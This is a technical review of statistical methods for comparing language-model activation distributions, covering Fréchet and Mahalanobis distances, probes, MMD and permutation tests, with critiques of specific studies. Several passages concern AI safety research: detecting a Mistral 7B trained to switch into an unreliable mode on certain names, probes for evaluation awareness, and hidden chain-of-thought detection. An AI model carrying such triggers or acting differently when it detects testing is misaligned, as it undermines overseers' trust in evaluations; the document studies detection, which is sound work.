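F(A, B) = ‖μ_A − μ_B‖² + Tr(Σ_A + Σ_B − 2(Σ_A^½ Σ_B Σ_A^½)^½)

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and the power ½ is the matrix square root. If both distributions are Gaussian, F is exactly W₂². When the covariance matrices are diagonal, the second term is the sum of the squared differences between standard deviations, which in the example is (3 − 1)² + (1 − 3)² = 8. Reporting the two terms separately shows how much of the distance comes from a shift in the mean and how much from a change in spread.

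F depends only on the mean and covariance of each set. For example, the four activations (14.24, 0), (5.76, 0), (10, 1.41) and (10, −1.41) form a cross, while A forms a rectangle, but the two sets have the same mean and covariance, so the Fréchet distance between them is 0. *Demystifying MMD GANs* (2018) therefore calls the Fréchet distance a pseudometric.

Researchers mostly use this distance to compare generated images with real ones, and have studied its sampling error closely. *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that for Gaussian data the usual estimate has a worst-case bias proportional to d²/n. The estimate therefore needs about d² samples, or nearly 17 million for a width of 4,096. With 100 activations from each of the two identical populations above, the estimated F would be about 7,200 instead of 0.

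Using the same number of samples in every comparison doesn't solve the problem. *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them* (Chong and Forsyth, 2019) shows that the bias also depends on the distribution being evaluated, so one image generator can score better than another merely because its bias is smaller. *Demystifying MMD GANs* proves that no unbiased estimator of FID exists. Chen and colleagues describe a 2,048-dimensional Gaussian example in which estimates from 50,000 samples consistently rank two distributions in the wrong order.

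Chong and Forsyth reduce the bias by extrapolating to an infinite sample. A simple version splits the samples into one third and two thirds, then computes 2 × F(two thirds) − F(one third). If the true distance is 5 and the bias is 600/n for n samples, 100 samples give 11 on average and 200 give 8, so the result averages 2 × 8 − 11 = 5. According to Chen and colleagues, this lowers the number of samples needed to about d^1.5, or 262,000 for a width of 4,096. Their own estimator needs a number of samples proportional to d, which they prove is the best possible.

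Pairing helps here too, because a prompt with no effect leaves the two sample covariances identical. But for unpaired sets of a few hundred activations, F mostly measures noise unless the researcher first projects the activations onto a few directions chosen from separate data. F is better suited to sets of tens of thousands of activations.

### Comparing generated activations with real ones

In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained models to generate realistic activations, using one billion activations from a middle layer of a Llama model. They wanted to use these models to repair activations that steering had pushed outside the normal range. Nobody can judge a generated activation by looking at it, so they computed the Fréchet distance between 50,000 generated activations and 50,000 real ones, taking one token per document.

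To get the noise floor, they also computed the distance between two sets of real activations, one from the training data and one from held-out data. They used sparse autoencoder (SAE) reconstructions of real activations as another comparison.

| Compared with real activations | Llama 1B (width 2,048) | Llama 8B (width 4,096) |
|---|---|---|
| Other real activations | 0.22 | 2.60 |
| Generated, smallest model | 0.68 | 5.93 |
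| Generated, largest model | 0.53 | (only one model) |
| SAE reconstructions | 1.99 | 6.91 |

For Llama 1B, the distance fell steadily as the generative model grew from 0.5 to 3.3 billion parameters. Even the smallest model was much closer to the real activations than the SAE was, although the SAE had the advantage of starting from them.

Luo and colleagues call the generated activations "near-indistinguishable" from real ones. The Llama 8B result supports this less well, since 5.93 is more than twice the noise floor and not far below the SAE's 6.91. Subtracting the floor would be a rough correction at best, because the bias differs between distributions. The two columns can't be compared with each other, because the models differ in width and in the scale of their activations.

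A low Fréchet distance shows only that the means and covariances match, so the team also plotted real and generated activations along the top principal components and used the generative model to reconstruct activations inside the running Llama 8B model. The reconstruction raised Llama's prediction loss by 0.051, compared with 0.198 for the SAE.

### Mahalanobis distance

A movement of one unit means more in a direction where activations hardly vary than in one where they vary widely. The Mahalanobis distance allows for this by dividing by the natural spread:

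D² = (ā − b̄)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (ā − b̄)

Σ is the covariance within the conditions, or within a reference condition. With A as the reference, the standard deviation along the first coordinate is 3, so a shift of one unit there counts as 1/3, while the same shift along the second counts as 1. D also corrects for correlated coordinates, which Euclidean distance counts more than once. Rotating the activations does not change D, but it can change a distance computed after standardising each coordinate separately.

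D is zero in the example because the centroids coincide, but the sets differ in how far their activations lie from A's mean. The average squared distance is 9/9 + 1/1 = 2 for A's activations and 1/9 + 9/1 = 9.11 for B's. A prompt that made activations less varied would lower the average below 2.

The research group EleutherAI used this version to detect unusual behaviour. It trained Mistral 7B to answer accurately when a prompt contained one group of names and to follow an unreliable rule when it contained another. The Mahalanobis distance from activations recorded during accurate answers detected the unreliable mode with an average AUROC of 0.871. Using only the top principal components lowered this to 0.796, so the discarded directions held useful information.

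Σ is hard to estimate because it has d(d + 1)/2 separate entries, or about 8.4 million for a width of 4,096. Two sets of 100 activations vary around their means in at most 198 directions. The estimated variance in the other 3,898 is zero, so the formula divides by zero. *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) describes the same limit for Hotelling's T², the classical test of whether two means differ. T² is D² multiplied by a factor that depends on the sample sizes.

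A common remedy is shrinkage, which mixes the estimated covariance with a multiple of the identity matrix I:

Σ_shrunk = (1 − α) Σ + α (Tr(Σ)/d) I

This gives every direction some variance. The Ledoit–Wolf method chooses α from the data. *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (Talur, Smirnov and Missault, 2023) tested shrinkage on a small language model with a width of 768, using the distance to recognise requests unlike any in the training data. The AUROC rose from 0.85 when the covariance was estimated from 60 activations to 0.99 when it was estimated from 30,000, with most of the improvement coming within the first 400. With only 60 activations, shrinkage with α = 0.1 raised the AUROC from 0.85 to 0.94. Keeping the variances and setting the rest of the covariance matrix to zero worked almost as well. With 1,500 activations from another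 dataset, shrinkage no longer helped.

These results suggest that a few hundred activations can be enough for a useful estimate. But the team had trained its model to sort requests into classes, which may have concentrated the variation in fewer directions than in a general chat model.

A study should report α because at α = 1 the result is just a rescaled Euclidean distance. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) reports α for this reason. It compared prompt conditions using six features and 50 inputs per condition. The Mahalanobis distance is preferable to cosine distance when a prompt may act in directions with little variance and there is enough reference data to estimate that variance.

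### Training a classifier to tell the conditions apart

Another approach is to measure how well a classifier can identify the prompt condition from a single activation. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, describe the procedure:

1. Label the activations from A as 0 and those from B as 1.
2. Shuffle them and set some aside for testing, keeping paired activations together.
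3. Train a classifier on the rest.
4. Measure its accuracy on the test activations.
5. Compare this accuracy with chance.

The usual classifier is a linear probe, which gives each activation a score s(x) = w·x + c and predicts B if the score is above zero. Accuracy depends on that cut-off, while AUROC depends only on the order of the scores:

AUROC = share of all pairs (a, b) with s(b) > s(a), counting ties as half

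If two activations from A score 0.1 and 0.4, and two from B score 0.3 and 0.9, the activation from B scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

A linear probe can miss a change in covariance. In the running example, every linear probe has an AUROC of 0.5, because both sets are symmetric around the same mean in every direction. A classifier that can use squared coordinates has an AUROC of 1, since the first coordinate is always 3 away from the mean in A and 1 away in B. Lopez-Paz and Oquab note that more flexible classifiers find more kinds of difference but need more training data, which leaves less for testing.

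As with learned kernels, the test data must be separate from the training data. With 200 activations in 4,096 dimensions, a linear probe can normally fit any labels perfectly, including random ones. *Better-Than-Chance Classification for Signal Detection* (Rosenblatt, Benjamini and colleagues, 2016) explains that training accuracy is then near 1 for both real and shuffled labels, so it is uninformative.

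Held-out accuracy is an inefficient way to detect a shift of the mean. Rosenblatt and colleagues calculate that, in large samples, a standard linear classifier tested on half the data needs at least 6.3 times as many samples as Hotelling's T² to detect the same shift. In simulations with 40 samples and 23 dimensions, tests of the mean also outperformed tests of accuracy. A probe is more useful for judging whether a monitor could recognise the condition from one activation.

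### Why AUROC stops ranking conditions

If the scores in each condition follow a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, and the two means are g apart, the AUROC is Φ(g/√2), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below z.

| Gap g | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best accuracy | 0.500 | 0.599 | 0.691 | 0.841 | 0.977 | 1.000 |
| AUROC | 0.500 | 0.638 | 0.760 | 0.921 | 0.998 | 1.000 |

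With 100 test activations per condition there are 10,000 pairs, and at g = 6 the probe will usually order them all correctly. Gaps of 6, 8 and 80 will therefore usually all give an AUROC of 1. If a deceptive prompt and an irrelevant prompt both reach 1, you can't tell from the AUROC which of them moved the activations further. In EleutherAI's experiments, the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of at least 0.988 on seven of ten tasks, so AUROC is of little use for ranking those seven.

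*Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (Arjovsky and Bottou, 2017) proves more generally that a classifier can perfectly distinguish two distributions that occupy separate regions, however close the regions are. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how well the best possible classifier can do, is then at its maximum of log 2. *From GAN to WGAN* (2019) illustrates this with two parallel line segments a distance θ apart. The divergence is log 2 for every θ above zero, while the Wasserstein distance is θ.

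If both conditions are Gaussian with the same covariance, the gap g for the best linear probe equals the Mahalanobis distance D. Reporting the gap between the average test scores, divided by their standard deviation within each condition, therefore preserves the ranking, because this measure keeps growing after the AUROC has reached 1.

### Small but consistent differences

The same formula explains why a probe can succeed on a tiny difference. Suppose activations have a length of about 40, and a prompt moves all of them by 0.01 in a direction where their standard deviation is 0.001. The gap is 10 standard deviations, so a well-trained probe has an AUROC of 1, while the cosine distance between the centroids is at most about 0.00000003. Both results are correct because the prompt's effect is very small but very reliable.

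A probe will also use any reliable difference, whether or not it relates to the concept under study. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained probes on activations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to distinguish test questions from ordinary user requests of similar length, and they did so almost perfectly. When Devbunova had user requests rewritten in a test format such as multiple choice, the probe at layer 24 classified 94.5% of them as tests. Rewriting the requests in a formal style without changing the layout had almost no effect, so the probe had mainly learned the layout.

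Training on prompts in which layout no longer predicted the label reduced the error to 7.2%. That probe may still have learned something other than the prompt's purpose, because the conversational "test" prompts all came from one dialogue dataset.

Simple baselines can reveal some of these shortcuts. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) reports an AUROC of 0.816 for a probe, compared with 0.584 for a classifier that used only prompt length and 0.598 for one that counted special characters. The paper concludes that the probe had learned meaningful features of evaluation. However, these baselines rule out only prompt length and special characters as explanations, and Devbunova's results show that layout could be another. A classifier that only counts words, like Noël's, would be a stricter baseline.

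## Testing whether a distance is larger than chance

Unlike a probe's AUROC, where 0.5 means chance, most distances have no fixed value that indicates chance. A researcher therefore has to estimate the noise floor and then test whether the observed distance exceeds it by more than chance would explain.

### Calculating the noise floor

Let V be the total variance of the activations, which is the sum of the variances of all the coordinates. The mean of n independent activations misses the population mean by an average squared distance of V/n. For two separate sets of sizes n and m with the same total variance, the expected squared distance between the centroids is therefore

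E‖ā − b̄‖² = ‖μ_A − μ_B‖² + V(1/n + 1/m).

The last term is the floor, which was about 82 in the earlier example with V = 4,096 and 100 activations in each set. Estimating V from the data and subtracting the floor gives an unbiased estimate, which is sometimes negative.

The biased squared MMD follows the same rule, because it is a squared distance between mean embeddings. With a Gaussian kernel, the total variance in the kernel's space is 1 − s, where s is the average kernel value between two different activations. If the prompts make no difference, the expected value is

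(1/n + 1/m)(1 − s).

With n = m = 50 and s = 0.368, the floor is 0.04 × 0.632 = 0.025. This value of s, exp(−1), is typical of high-dimensional data when h² is half the median squared distance. If h² equals the median squared distance, s is about 0.607 and the floor drops to 0.016. A biased squared MMD of 0.03 from 50 unpaired questions per prompt would be mostly noise with the first choice of h² and about half noise with the second.

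For the cosine distance between centroids, the approximation from the section on cosine distances gives a floor of roughly

(1/n + 1/m)(1 − c)/(2c),

where c is the average cosine between unrelated activations of similar length. With 100 activations in each set, the floor is about 0.019 for the average cosine of 0.35 found in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.006 for the 0.62 found in Qwen3-8B. The same distance could be noise in one model and a real effect in the other.

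These formulas assume that the two sets contain different questions. In paired sets, the floor is 1/n times the average squared length of rᵢ, the question-specific part of the prompt's effect. If that average is 100, the floor for 100 questions is 1 instead of 82.

### Splitting one condition in half

Some measures, such as the Wasserstein distance, have no simple formula for the distance expected by chance. A researcher can estimate it by randomly splitting the activations from one prompt into two halves, measuring the distance between the halves, and averaging over many such splits. Because both halves come from the same prompt, they differ only in which questions produced the activations. Luo and colleagues did much the same by comparing real activations with other real activations.

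The halves are smaller than the full sets, which raises the floor. Splitting 100 questions gives two sets of 50, and the expected squared distance between their centroids is twice that for two sets of 100. The simplest solution is to use halves for the main comparison as well:

- Floor: questions 1–50 under prompt A against questions 51–100 under prompt A.
- Comparison: questions 1–50 under prompt A against questions 51–100 under prompt B.

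Both comparisons are between 50 activations and 50 from other questions, so a consistent gap between the two averages must come from the prompt. Because this check doesn't use pairing, it may miss a small effect.

In *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) use a similar baseline for a model's answers. They sample several answers to one prompt and measure how similar these are to each other. They then compare those similarities with the same answers' similarities to answers given under an altered prompt.

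### The permutation test for unpaired sets

The floor is only an average, so a single distance can exceed it by luck. A permutation test shows how often that would happen. Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014), in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, describe the version for unpaired sets:

1. Calculate the distance between A and B.
2. Put all n + m activations into one pool, randomly choose n of them as the new A, and call the rest B.
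3. Calculate the distance between the new sets.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, for example 9,999.
5. Count the shuffles b that gave a distance at least as large as the original.

With N random shuffles, the p-value is (b + 1)/(N + 1), where b is the number of shuffles that give a distance at least as large as the original. With very small sets, every possible split can be counted instead. For example, if A = {0, 1} and B = {2, 3}, the distance between their means is 2. There are six ways to choose two of the four numbers as A, and two of them give a distance of 2: the original split and the same split with A and B swapped. The p-value is therefore 2/6, or about 0.33. With only two activations in each set, it can't be smaller than this, however far apart the sets are.

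*Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) explains why the formula adds 1. The original labelling is one of the possible labellings, so the p-value can't be zero. Software that reports b/N produces false discoveries across many tests. With 1,000 shuffles for each of 30,000 genes, about 30 genes would have a p-value of exactly zero even if none had any effect, and no correction for multiple testing would remove them.

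The test works with any distance. Each shuffled pair of sets has the same sizes as the original pair, so the noise floor affects both the shuffled and the original distances. A researcher who chooses the layer or bandwidth that gives the largest distance must redo that selection in every shuffle, or make it on separate data.

The test assumes that, if the prompts make no difference, the pooled activations are exchangeable, meaning every order of them is equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this condition. *A Kernel Two-Sample Test Invariant under Group Action* (2026) notes that when the condition holds, the test keeps the false positive rate at or below the chosen level for any sample size.

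### Swapping labels within each question

Paired sets break this assumption, because aᵢ and bᵢ come from the same question and resemble each other. The researcher therefore shuffles within pairs, swapping aᵢ and bᵢ with probability 1/2 for each question, and recalculates the distance after going through all the questions. The remaining steps are the same.

Suppose three questions have the activations 0, 10 and 20 under one prompt and 1, 11 and 21 under another, so the means differ by 1. A pooled test splits all six numbers into two groups of three, and 14 of the 20 possible splits give a difference at least that large, so p = 0.7. A paired test only swaps the two numbers for the same question, and two of the eight possible labellings give a difference of 1, so p = 0.25. With ten questions spaced in the same way, the pooled p-value rises above 0.9, while the paired p-value falls to 2/1,024,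 or about 0.002. The paired test is much more sensitive here because it ignores the large differences between questions.

The paired test assumes that, if the prompts make no difference, swapping the two activations for any question leaves the data just as probable. It also needs at least six questions to reach p < 0.05, because five questions give only 32 labellings, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/32.

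A small p-value from this test is easy to over-interpret, because an irrelevant change of wording will usually pass the test as well. To test for an effect specific to deception, a researcher can treat each wording of the prompt as one observation. In the design proposed earlier, there were nine deceptive wordings and nine irrelevant ones. The researcher would:

1. Measure the distance from the neutral centroid to the centroid for each of the 18 wordings.
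2. Subtract the average distance for the irrelevant wordings from the average for the deceptive ones.
3. Shuffle the labels "deceptive" and "irrelevant" among the 18 wordings and recalculate the difference.

There are 48,620 ways to assign the labels, so the smallest possible p-value is about 0.00002. With three wordings per condition, there are only 20 ways, and the smallest possible p-value is 0.05. Adding questions wouldn't lower this limit.

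### Tokens and rewordings are not independent samples

Thousands of activations from a few texts are not thousands of independent samples, because neighbouring tokens share a topic and a sentence, and attention copies information between them. Shuffling individual tokens spreads each text over both sets, which makes the shuffled sets much more alike than two sets with no texts in common would be. Too few shuffles then give a distance at least as large as the original, so the p-value is too small.

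Chwialkowski, Sejdinovic and Gretton (2014), in *A Wild Bootstrap for Degenerate Kernel Tests*, measured this problem by applying an MMD permutation test to pairs of sequences with the same underlying distribution. The test should have found a difference only about 5% of the time.

| Data | False positives, permutation test | False positives, wild bootstrap |
|---|---|---|
| Both samples independent | 4.0% | 1.2% |
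| One sample with dependent neighbours | 52.8% | 5.2% |
| Both samples with dependent neighbours | 68.0% | 6.0% |
| Synthetic sounds, three sample sizes | 96.5–99.5% | 11.4–14.5% |

The wild bootstrap is an alternative to shuffling. It leaves the observations in order and multiplies each kernel value k(xᵢ, xⱼ) by two random weights, Wᵢ and Wⱼ. The weights change gradually along the sequence, so neighbouring observations get similar weights and the dependence between them remains. A different version of the method, used for the sounds, still gave more than twice the intended rate of false positives.

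Rewordings of one question cause the same problem. If n questions each appear in k versions, and the activations of two versions of a question have a correlation of ρ, the average over all of them is only as precise as an average over

nk / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent activations. For 100 questions in ten versions with ρ = 0.9, this is 1,000/9.1, or about 110.

The safest approach is to average the activations over the tokens of each response, or over the versions of each question, and treat each average as one observation. Another is to move all the activations from one source together when shuffling. Ecologists face the same issue when they sample one animal repeatedly. *Drivers of gut microbiome variation within and between groups*, a study of a wild primate, moved all samples from one individual as a block.

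### Prompt Detective

Prompt Detective applies a within-question test to a model's answers. Levin and colleagues developed it in 2025 to find out whether a chatbot was running on a particular system prompt. Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, describe the method and use it to detect system prompts that give a model an ideological slant:

1. Put each task prompt to the model k times under both system prompts.
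2. Convert every answer into a vector with a separate text encoder.
3. Average the vectors for each system prompt and calculate the cosine similarity s between the two averages.
4. For each task prompt, pool its 2k vectors and randomly deal them into two groups of k. Recalculate the cosine similarity between the overall averages.
5. Repeat step 4 many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a similarity of s or less.

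Shuffling within each task prompt keeps the mix of topics the same in both groups, so differences between topics can't produce a difference between the averages. Many encoders add a large offset to every vector, but this offset is also present in every shuffle, so it doesn't invalidate the p-value.

Kröger and Barkett tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4 with religious prompts, prompts based on conspiracy theories, and Grok's own system prompt. Across all experiments, the method detected 444 of 454 changed prompts at a threshold of 0.05. It also raised a false alarm in 5 of 196 comparisons (2.6%) where the prompt had not changed. Their formula leaves out the added 1, so its p-values can be zero.

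Prompt Detective encodes only the text of the answers, so it would miss a prompt that changed the model's activations without changing its answers. The shuffling scheme would work equally well on activations averaged over each answer. For activations at the last token of the prompt, repeated runs give the same value, so k is effectively 1 and the scheme becomes the paired test described above.

### The trap in pairwise distances

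In *Identity as Attractor*, Vasilenko (2026) asked whether different versions of a document that defines an AI agent's identity put a model in similar internal states. Vasilenko compared the original document, seven paraphrases and seven documents describing other agents by averaging Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's activations over all the tokens of each document and calculating cosine distances between the averages. At layer 8, the average distance was 0.0106 among the eight versions and 0.0260 between those versions and the documents describing other agents.

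The eight versions form 28 pairs with each other and 56 pairs with the seven other documents. The study's main test, a Welch t-test, treated the resulting 84 distances as independent and gave p = 4.6 × 10⁻²⁸. But the distances come from only 15 documents, and each version appears in 7 of the 28 distances within the group and 7 of the 56 between groups. One unusual paraphrase would therefore change 14 distances at once, so the t-test greatly overstates the evidence.

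Vasilenko also ran a permutation test with 10,000 shuffles, none of which produced a larger difference than the one observed, and reported p < 0.0001. The paper doesn't state whether the test shuffled documents or distances. There are only 6,435 ways to divide 15 documents into groups of eight and seven, so if the test shuffled documents, the smallest possible p-value was 1/6,435, or about 0.00016, and the reported value is too low. There are about 10²² ways to choose 28 distances out of 84, so shuffling distances could produce the reported value, but it would repeat the t-test's mistake.

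The correct test is to shuffle the documents' labels and recalculate both averages. Rauba and colleagues do this with model answers, and they point out that the similarity scores themselves can't be shuffled because they are correlated. In biology, *The metabolic domestication syndrome of budding yeast* compared distances between populations by shuffling their group labels. In the identity-document study, every distance within the group at layer 8 was smaller than every distance between groups, so a correct test would probably also have given a very small p-value.

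Even a correct p-value wouldn't show that identity documents are special, because seven paraphrases of one text should be closer to it than texts on other subjects, such as a fitness coach or a lawyer. Vasilenko checked this by paraphrasing a document about a financial analyst, and the paraphrases also clustered together, with an average distance of 0.0120 at layer 8. The clustering depended on averaging over tokens. At the last token of the full document, the average distance was 0.234 within the group and 0.238 between groups.

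Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups, which gives about 4.4 at layer 8. The study reports 1.91, which matches dividing by the standard deviation of all 84 distances combined. With groups of 28 and 56, that version can't exceed about 2.12, so large and very large gaps give nearly the same value. Vasilenko concluded that shortening the documents to 512 tokens strengthened the effect, because d rose from 1.91 to 3.09. But 3.09 is above that limit, so the two values must come from different formulas and don't support the conclusion.

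### A hallucination detector that uses p-values as scores

Oblovatny, Kuleshova and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Distances-Based Hallucination Detection in LLMs with RAG*, used a p-value differently. They studied models that answer from documents in the prompt and sometimes add unsupported claims. They expected the hidden states of an unsupported answer to be further from those of the prompt than the hidden states of a supported answer are.

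One study measured the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the prompt's tokens and each answer's tokens, using the outputs of up to six attention heads (the parallel parts of an attention layer). It calculated a p-value for each head from 2,048 wild-bootstrap samples and scored the answer by averaging 1 − p over the heads. Across five datasets and three models, this score had a higher AUROC than the raw MMD in 11 of 15 comparisons, with an average of 0.69 compared with 0.66. Many of the individual differences were no larger than the variation between data splits, but on one question-answering dataset the p-value score's AUROC was 0.09 higher for both Llama-2 models.

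This is probably because answers differ in length. An MMD from 10 tokens is much noisier than one from 200, and a p-value takes this into account. But p-values are not better measures of distance in general, because a longer answer gives a smaller p-value for the same true distance. Also, 2,048 bootstrap samples can't distinguish between p-values below about 0.0005. Dividing the MMD by its standard deviation under the bootstrap would also adjust for noise, without this limit.

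These p-values are also unlikely to be accurate as probabilities. The proof behind the wild bootstrap assumes that the two sequences are independent, but a model generates its answer from the prompt. The weights of neighbouring tokens had a correlation of only 0.37, so the method accounted for dependence over just a few tokens. The detector only needs scores that rank answers correctly, so neither problem prevents it from working.

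### Significance and effect size

A p-value depends on the number of samples as well as on the size of the effect. Suppose a prompt shifts activations in one direction by a tenth of the standard deviation of the paired differences in that direction. An ordinary paired test would typically give these results:

| Questions | Shift in standard deviations | Typical p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.32 |
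| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.0016 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | Below 10⁻²² |

Nothing about the model has changed between the rows. Ranking prompts, layers or models by p-value would therefore partly rank them by sample size.

An effect size can also mislead without a significance test. Rauba and colleagues measured how much nine models' answers to a medical question changed when the prompt assigned them one of eight roles. All 72 effect sizes were at least 0.12, but 54 were not significant, so much of a typical value was probably noise. The conference reviewer role had an effect size of 0.28 in both GPT-4 and Mistral-7B, but the effect was significant only in GPT-4.

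A nonsignificant result doesn't show that two prompts have the same effect, especially in a wide layer. Reddi and colleagues shifted one coordinate of a Gaussian by a fixed amount and added more and more coordinates of pure noise. The MMD test became less able to detect the shift at every bandwidth they tried, even though the two distributions were theoretically just as easy to distinguish.

A published comparison should include the following:

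| What to report | Why |
|---|---|
| The distance, its estimator, and any kernel and bandwidth | *Bellman Contraction under MMD* (2026) points out that multiplying a kernel by a constant multiplies the squared MMD by the same constant |
| The noise floor for the same sample sizes | Shows how much of the distance sampling could produce |
| The distances for paraphrases and irrelevant prompts | Shows whether the effect is large compared with that of an ordinary change of wording |
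| The p-value, the number of shuffles and what the test shuffled | Lets readers check the assumption of independence and the smallest possible p-value |
| The number of separate questions and of separate wordings | The number of activations can greatly exceed the number of independent samples |
| Every layer and token position tested | Searching 32 layers calls for a stricter threshold, such as 0.05/32 |

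With invented numbers, the main result might read: "At layer 16, the deceptive prompts moved the centroid by 0.21 times the average activation length. The noise floor was 0.02, and irrelevant prompts moved the centroid by 0.09 (p = 0.003, shuffling 18 wordings, 400 questions)." In this example, the deceptive prompts had more than twice the effect of the irrelevant ones, which the p-value alone would not show.

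## Choosing a metric: studies that compare several on the same data

The formulas show which differences each distance can detect, but not how often the choice of distance changes a conclusion in practice. Several studies have calculated more than one distance on the same data. Some used activations, and others used output embeddings, which are vectors that a separate text encoder produces from the model's answers. Results from output embeddings may not apply to activations, because developers usually train encoders to give texts with similar meanings nearby vectors, while a language model's training doesn't directly require this of its activations.

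### Large differences usually get the same ranking

Qiao and colleagues compared embeddings of outputs. They gave the same 10,000 prompts to 32 models from six families and measured the distance between all 496 pairs of models. For their simplest measure, they encoded each answer as one vector, took the Euclidean distance between two models' answers to the same prompt, and averaged over the prompts. For another, they kept a vector for every token, calculated the squared MMD between the two answers' token vectors, and averaged that over the prompts.

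MMD and a plain average had a rank correlation of 0.98 across the 496 pairs of models, and 28 of the 32 models had the same nearest neighbour under both. Switching to a different encoder changed the ranking more than switching between the two measures, with correlations of 0.92–0.93.

This was an easy case for agreement between the two measures because the distances varied widely. GPT-2 was on average 88.5 units from the other models, while the closest pair was only 6.8 apart. Averaging over 10,000 prompts also removes most of the sampling noise. When both answers are a single token, the squared MMD is an increasing function of the Euclidean distance, so the two measures must order such pairs in the same way. Comparing system prompts is a harder case, because two prompts in one model will often differ less than two models do, and a typical study has only a few hundred questions.

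The team also tried the Gromov–Wasserstein discrepancy, which compares the distances among one model's answers with those among another's. Like CKA, it ignores where the two sets lie relative to each other. Its correlation with the average distance was only 0.77. Noise may explain part of the drop, because this calculation used just 256 of the prompts.

*Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) measured the distance between two emotions by how well a classifier separated the activations of texts expressing them, and used these distances to map the emotions. Repeating the analysis with cosine distances between the emotions' centroids supported the same main findings.

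Some metrics look different but produce the same ranking. *Beyond frequency measures* (2026), which tracks how scientific terms change their meaning, found that one divided by the cosine similarity performed identically to cosine distance. The two give the same order as long as the similarities are positive. Converting a cosine to an angle also leaves the order unchanged.

### Small differences don't

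Rauba and colleagues also used embeddings of outputs in their audit. They repeated their test of eight assigned roles, such as nurse or comedian, with six distances. The table shows four of them and leaves out two versions of energy distance, which gave much the same results.

| Role | Energy | Euclidean | Wasserstein | Jensen–Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child | 0.36 | 57.03 | 4.57 | 0.31 |
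| Comedian | 0.30 | 54.99 | 4.36 | 0.31 |
| Conference reviewer | 0.15 | 52.63 | 4.55 | 0.30 |
| Medical supervisor | 0.07 | 37.34 | 1.60 | 0.21 |
| Doctor | 0.06 | 31.95 | 2.72 | 0.20 |
| Robot from the future | 0.05 | 40.95 | 2.47 | 0.22 |
| Nurse | 0.05 | 34.63 | 2.56 | 0.20 |
| Medical practitioner | 0.04 | 40.88 | 1.57 | 0.22 |
| **Roles with p < 0.05** | **8** | **3** | **3** | **2** |

The magnitudes differ enormously because the distances have different units. The child, the comedian and the reviewer have the three largest effects by every distance, but the order of the other five roles depends on the distance. Rauba and colleagues' conclusion that the ranking is consistent therefore holds only for the top three. Of the other five, the doctor has the largest effect by Wasserstein distance and the smallest by Euclidean distance, and the rank correlation between the two distances is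 −0.70. None of the five effects is significant by either distance, so their order is probably mostly noise.

The paper's summary also describes the significance decisions as consistent, which is hard to reconcile with counts of 8, 3, 3 and 2. An auditor using energy distance would conclude that all four medical roles change the answers, while one using the Jensen–Shannon divergence would find no evidence that any of them does. Energy distance is probably more sensitive here, because a valid permutation test keeps false positives rare whichever distance is used, and it would be surprising if telling a model to act as a nurse had no effect on its wording.

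The encoder mattered at least as much as the metric in this study too. With the Jensen–Shannon divergence, three of the eight roles had a significant effect in GPT-3.5 under the default encoder, and all eight did under each of three other encoders. The effect of the child role was 1.6 times that of the doctor role under the default encoder and between 6 and 12 times under the others.

### A training method in which cosine distance did worse

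*Hidden States Know Where Reasoning Diverges* measured distances between activations and tested whether they improved a model's training. In the usual method for training a model on maths problems, the model makes several attempts at each problem and a program checks the final answers. Training then makes the correct attempts more probable and the incorrect ones less probable. Every token in an attempt gets equal credit or blame, even if the attempt was sound for 300 tokens before going wrong.

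The paper uses distances to find the tokens that deserve more of the credit or blame:

1. Cut each attempt into overlapping spans of 100 tokens, with a new span every 25 tokens.
2. Measure the Wasserstein distance from a span's last-layer activations to those of every span in the attempts with the opposite outcome, and keep the smallest.
3. Divide it by the average length of the activations.
4. Give each token the largest value among the spans that contain it, and multiply its credit or blame by that value.

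A span unlike anything in the opposing attempts is probably where the reasoning diverged, so its tokens get more weight. The table gives the average accuracy on five maths benchmarks, using the best checkpoint from each of three training runs.

| Model | Usual method | With Wasserstein weights |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.6% | 51.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 24.7% | 26.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 45.4% | 46.9% |

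Using Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the team then replaced the Wasserstein distance with the Chamfer distance, MMD, or the cosine distance between the span means. The Chamfer distance uses the distance from each vector in either set to the nearest vector in the other. Wasserstein, Chamfer and MMD all peaked above the usual method's 48.84%, with Wasserstein slightly ahead. Cosine distance levelled off at 48.37%.

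The experiment can't establish the paper's explanation, which may still be right, that the average direction of a span is an unreliable guide to the quality of the reasoning and that the whole distribution is needed. Cosine distance between means ignores both the spread and the length of the activations, so either could explain its poor result. The team didn't test Euclidean distance between means, which ignores only the spread. MMD's success doesn't establish the explanation either, because a Gaussian MMD with a wide bandwidth mostly measures the shift of the mean. The gap of 0.47 percentage points between cosine and the usual method is smaller than the 0.8-point standard deviation between training runs in the main results, so the evidence that cosine distance failed to help is stronger than the evidence that it did harm.

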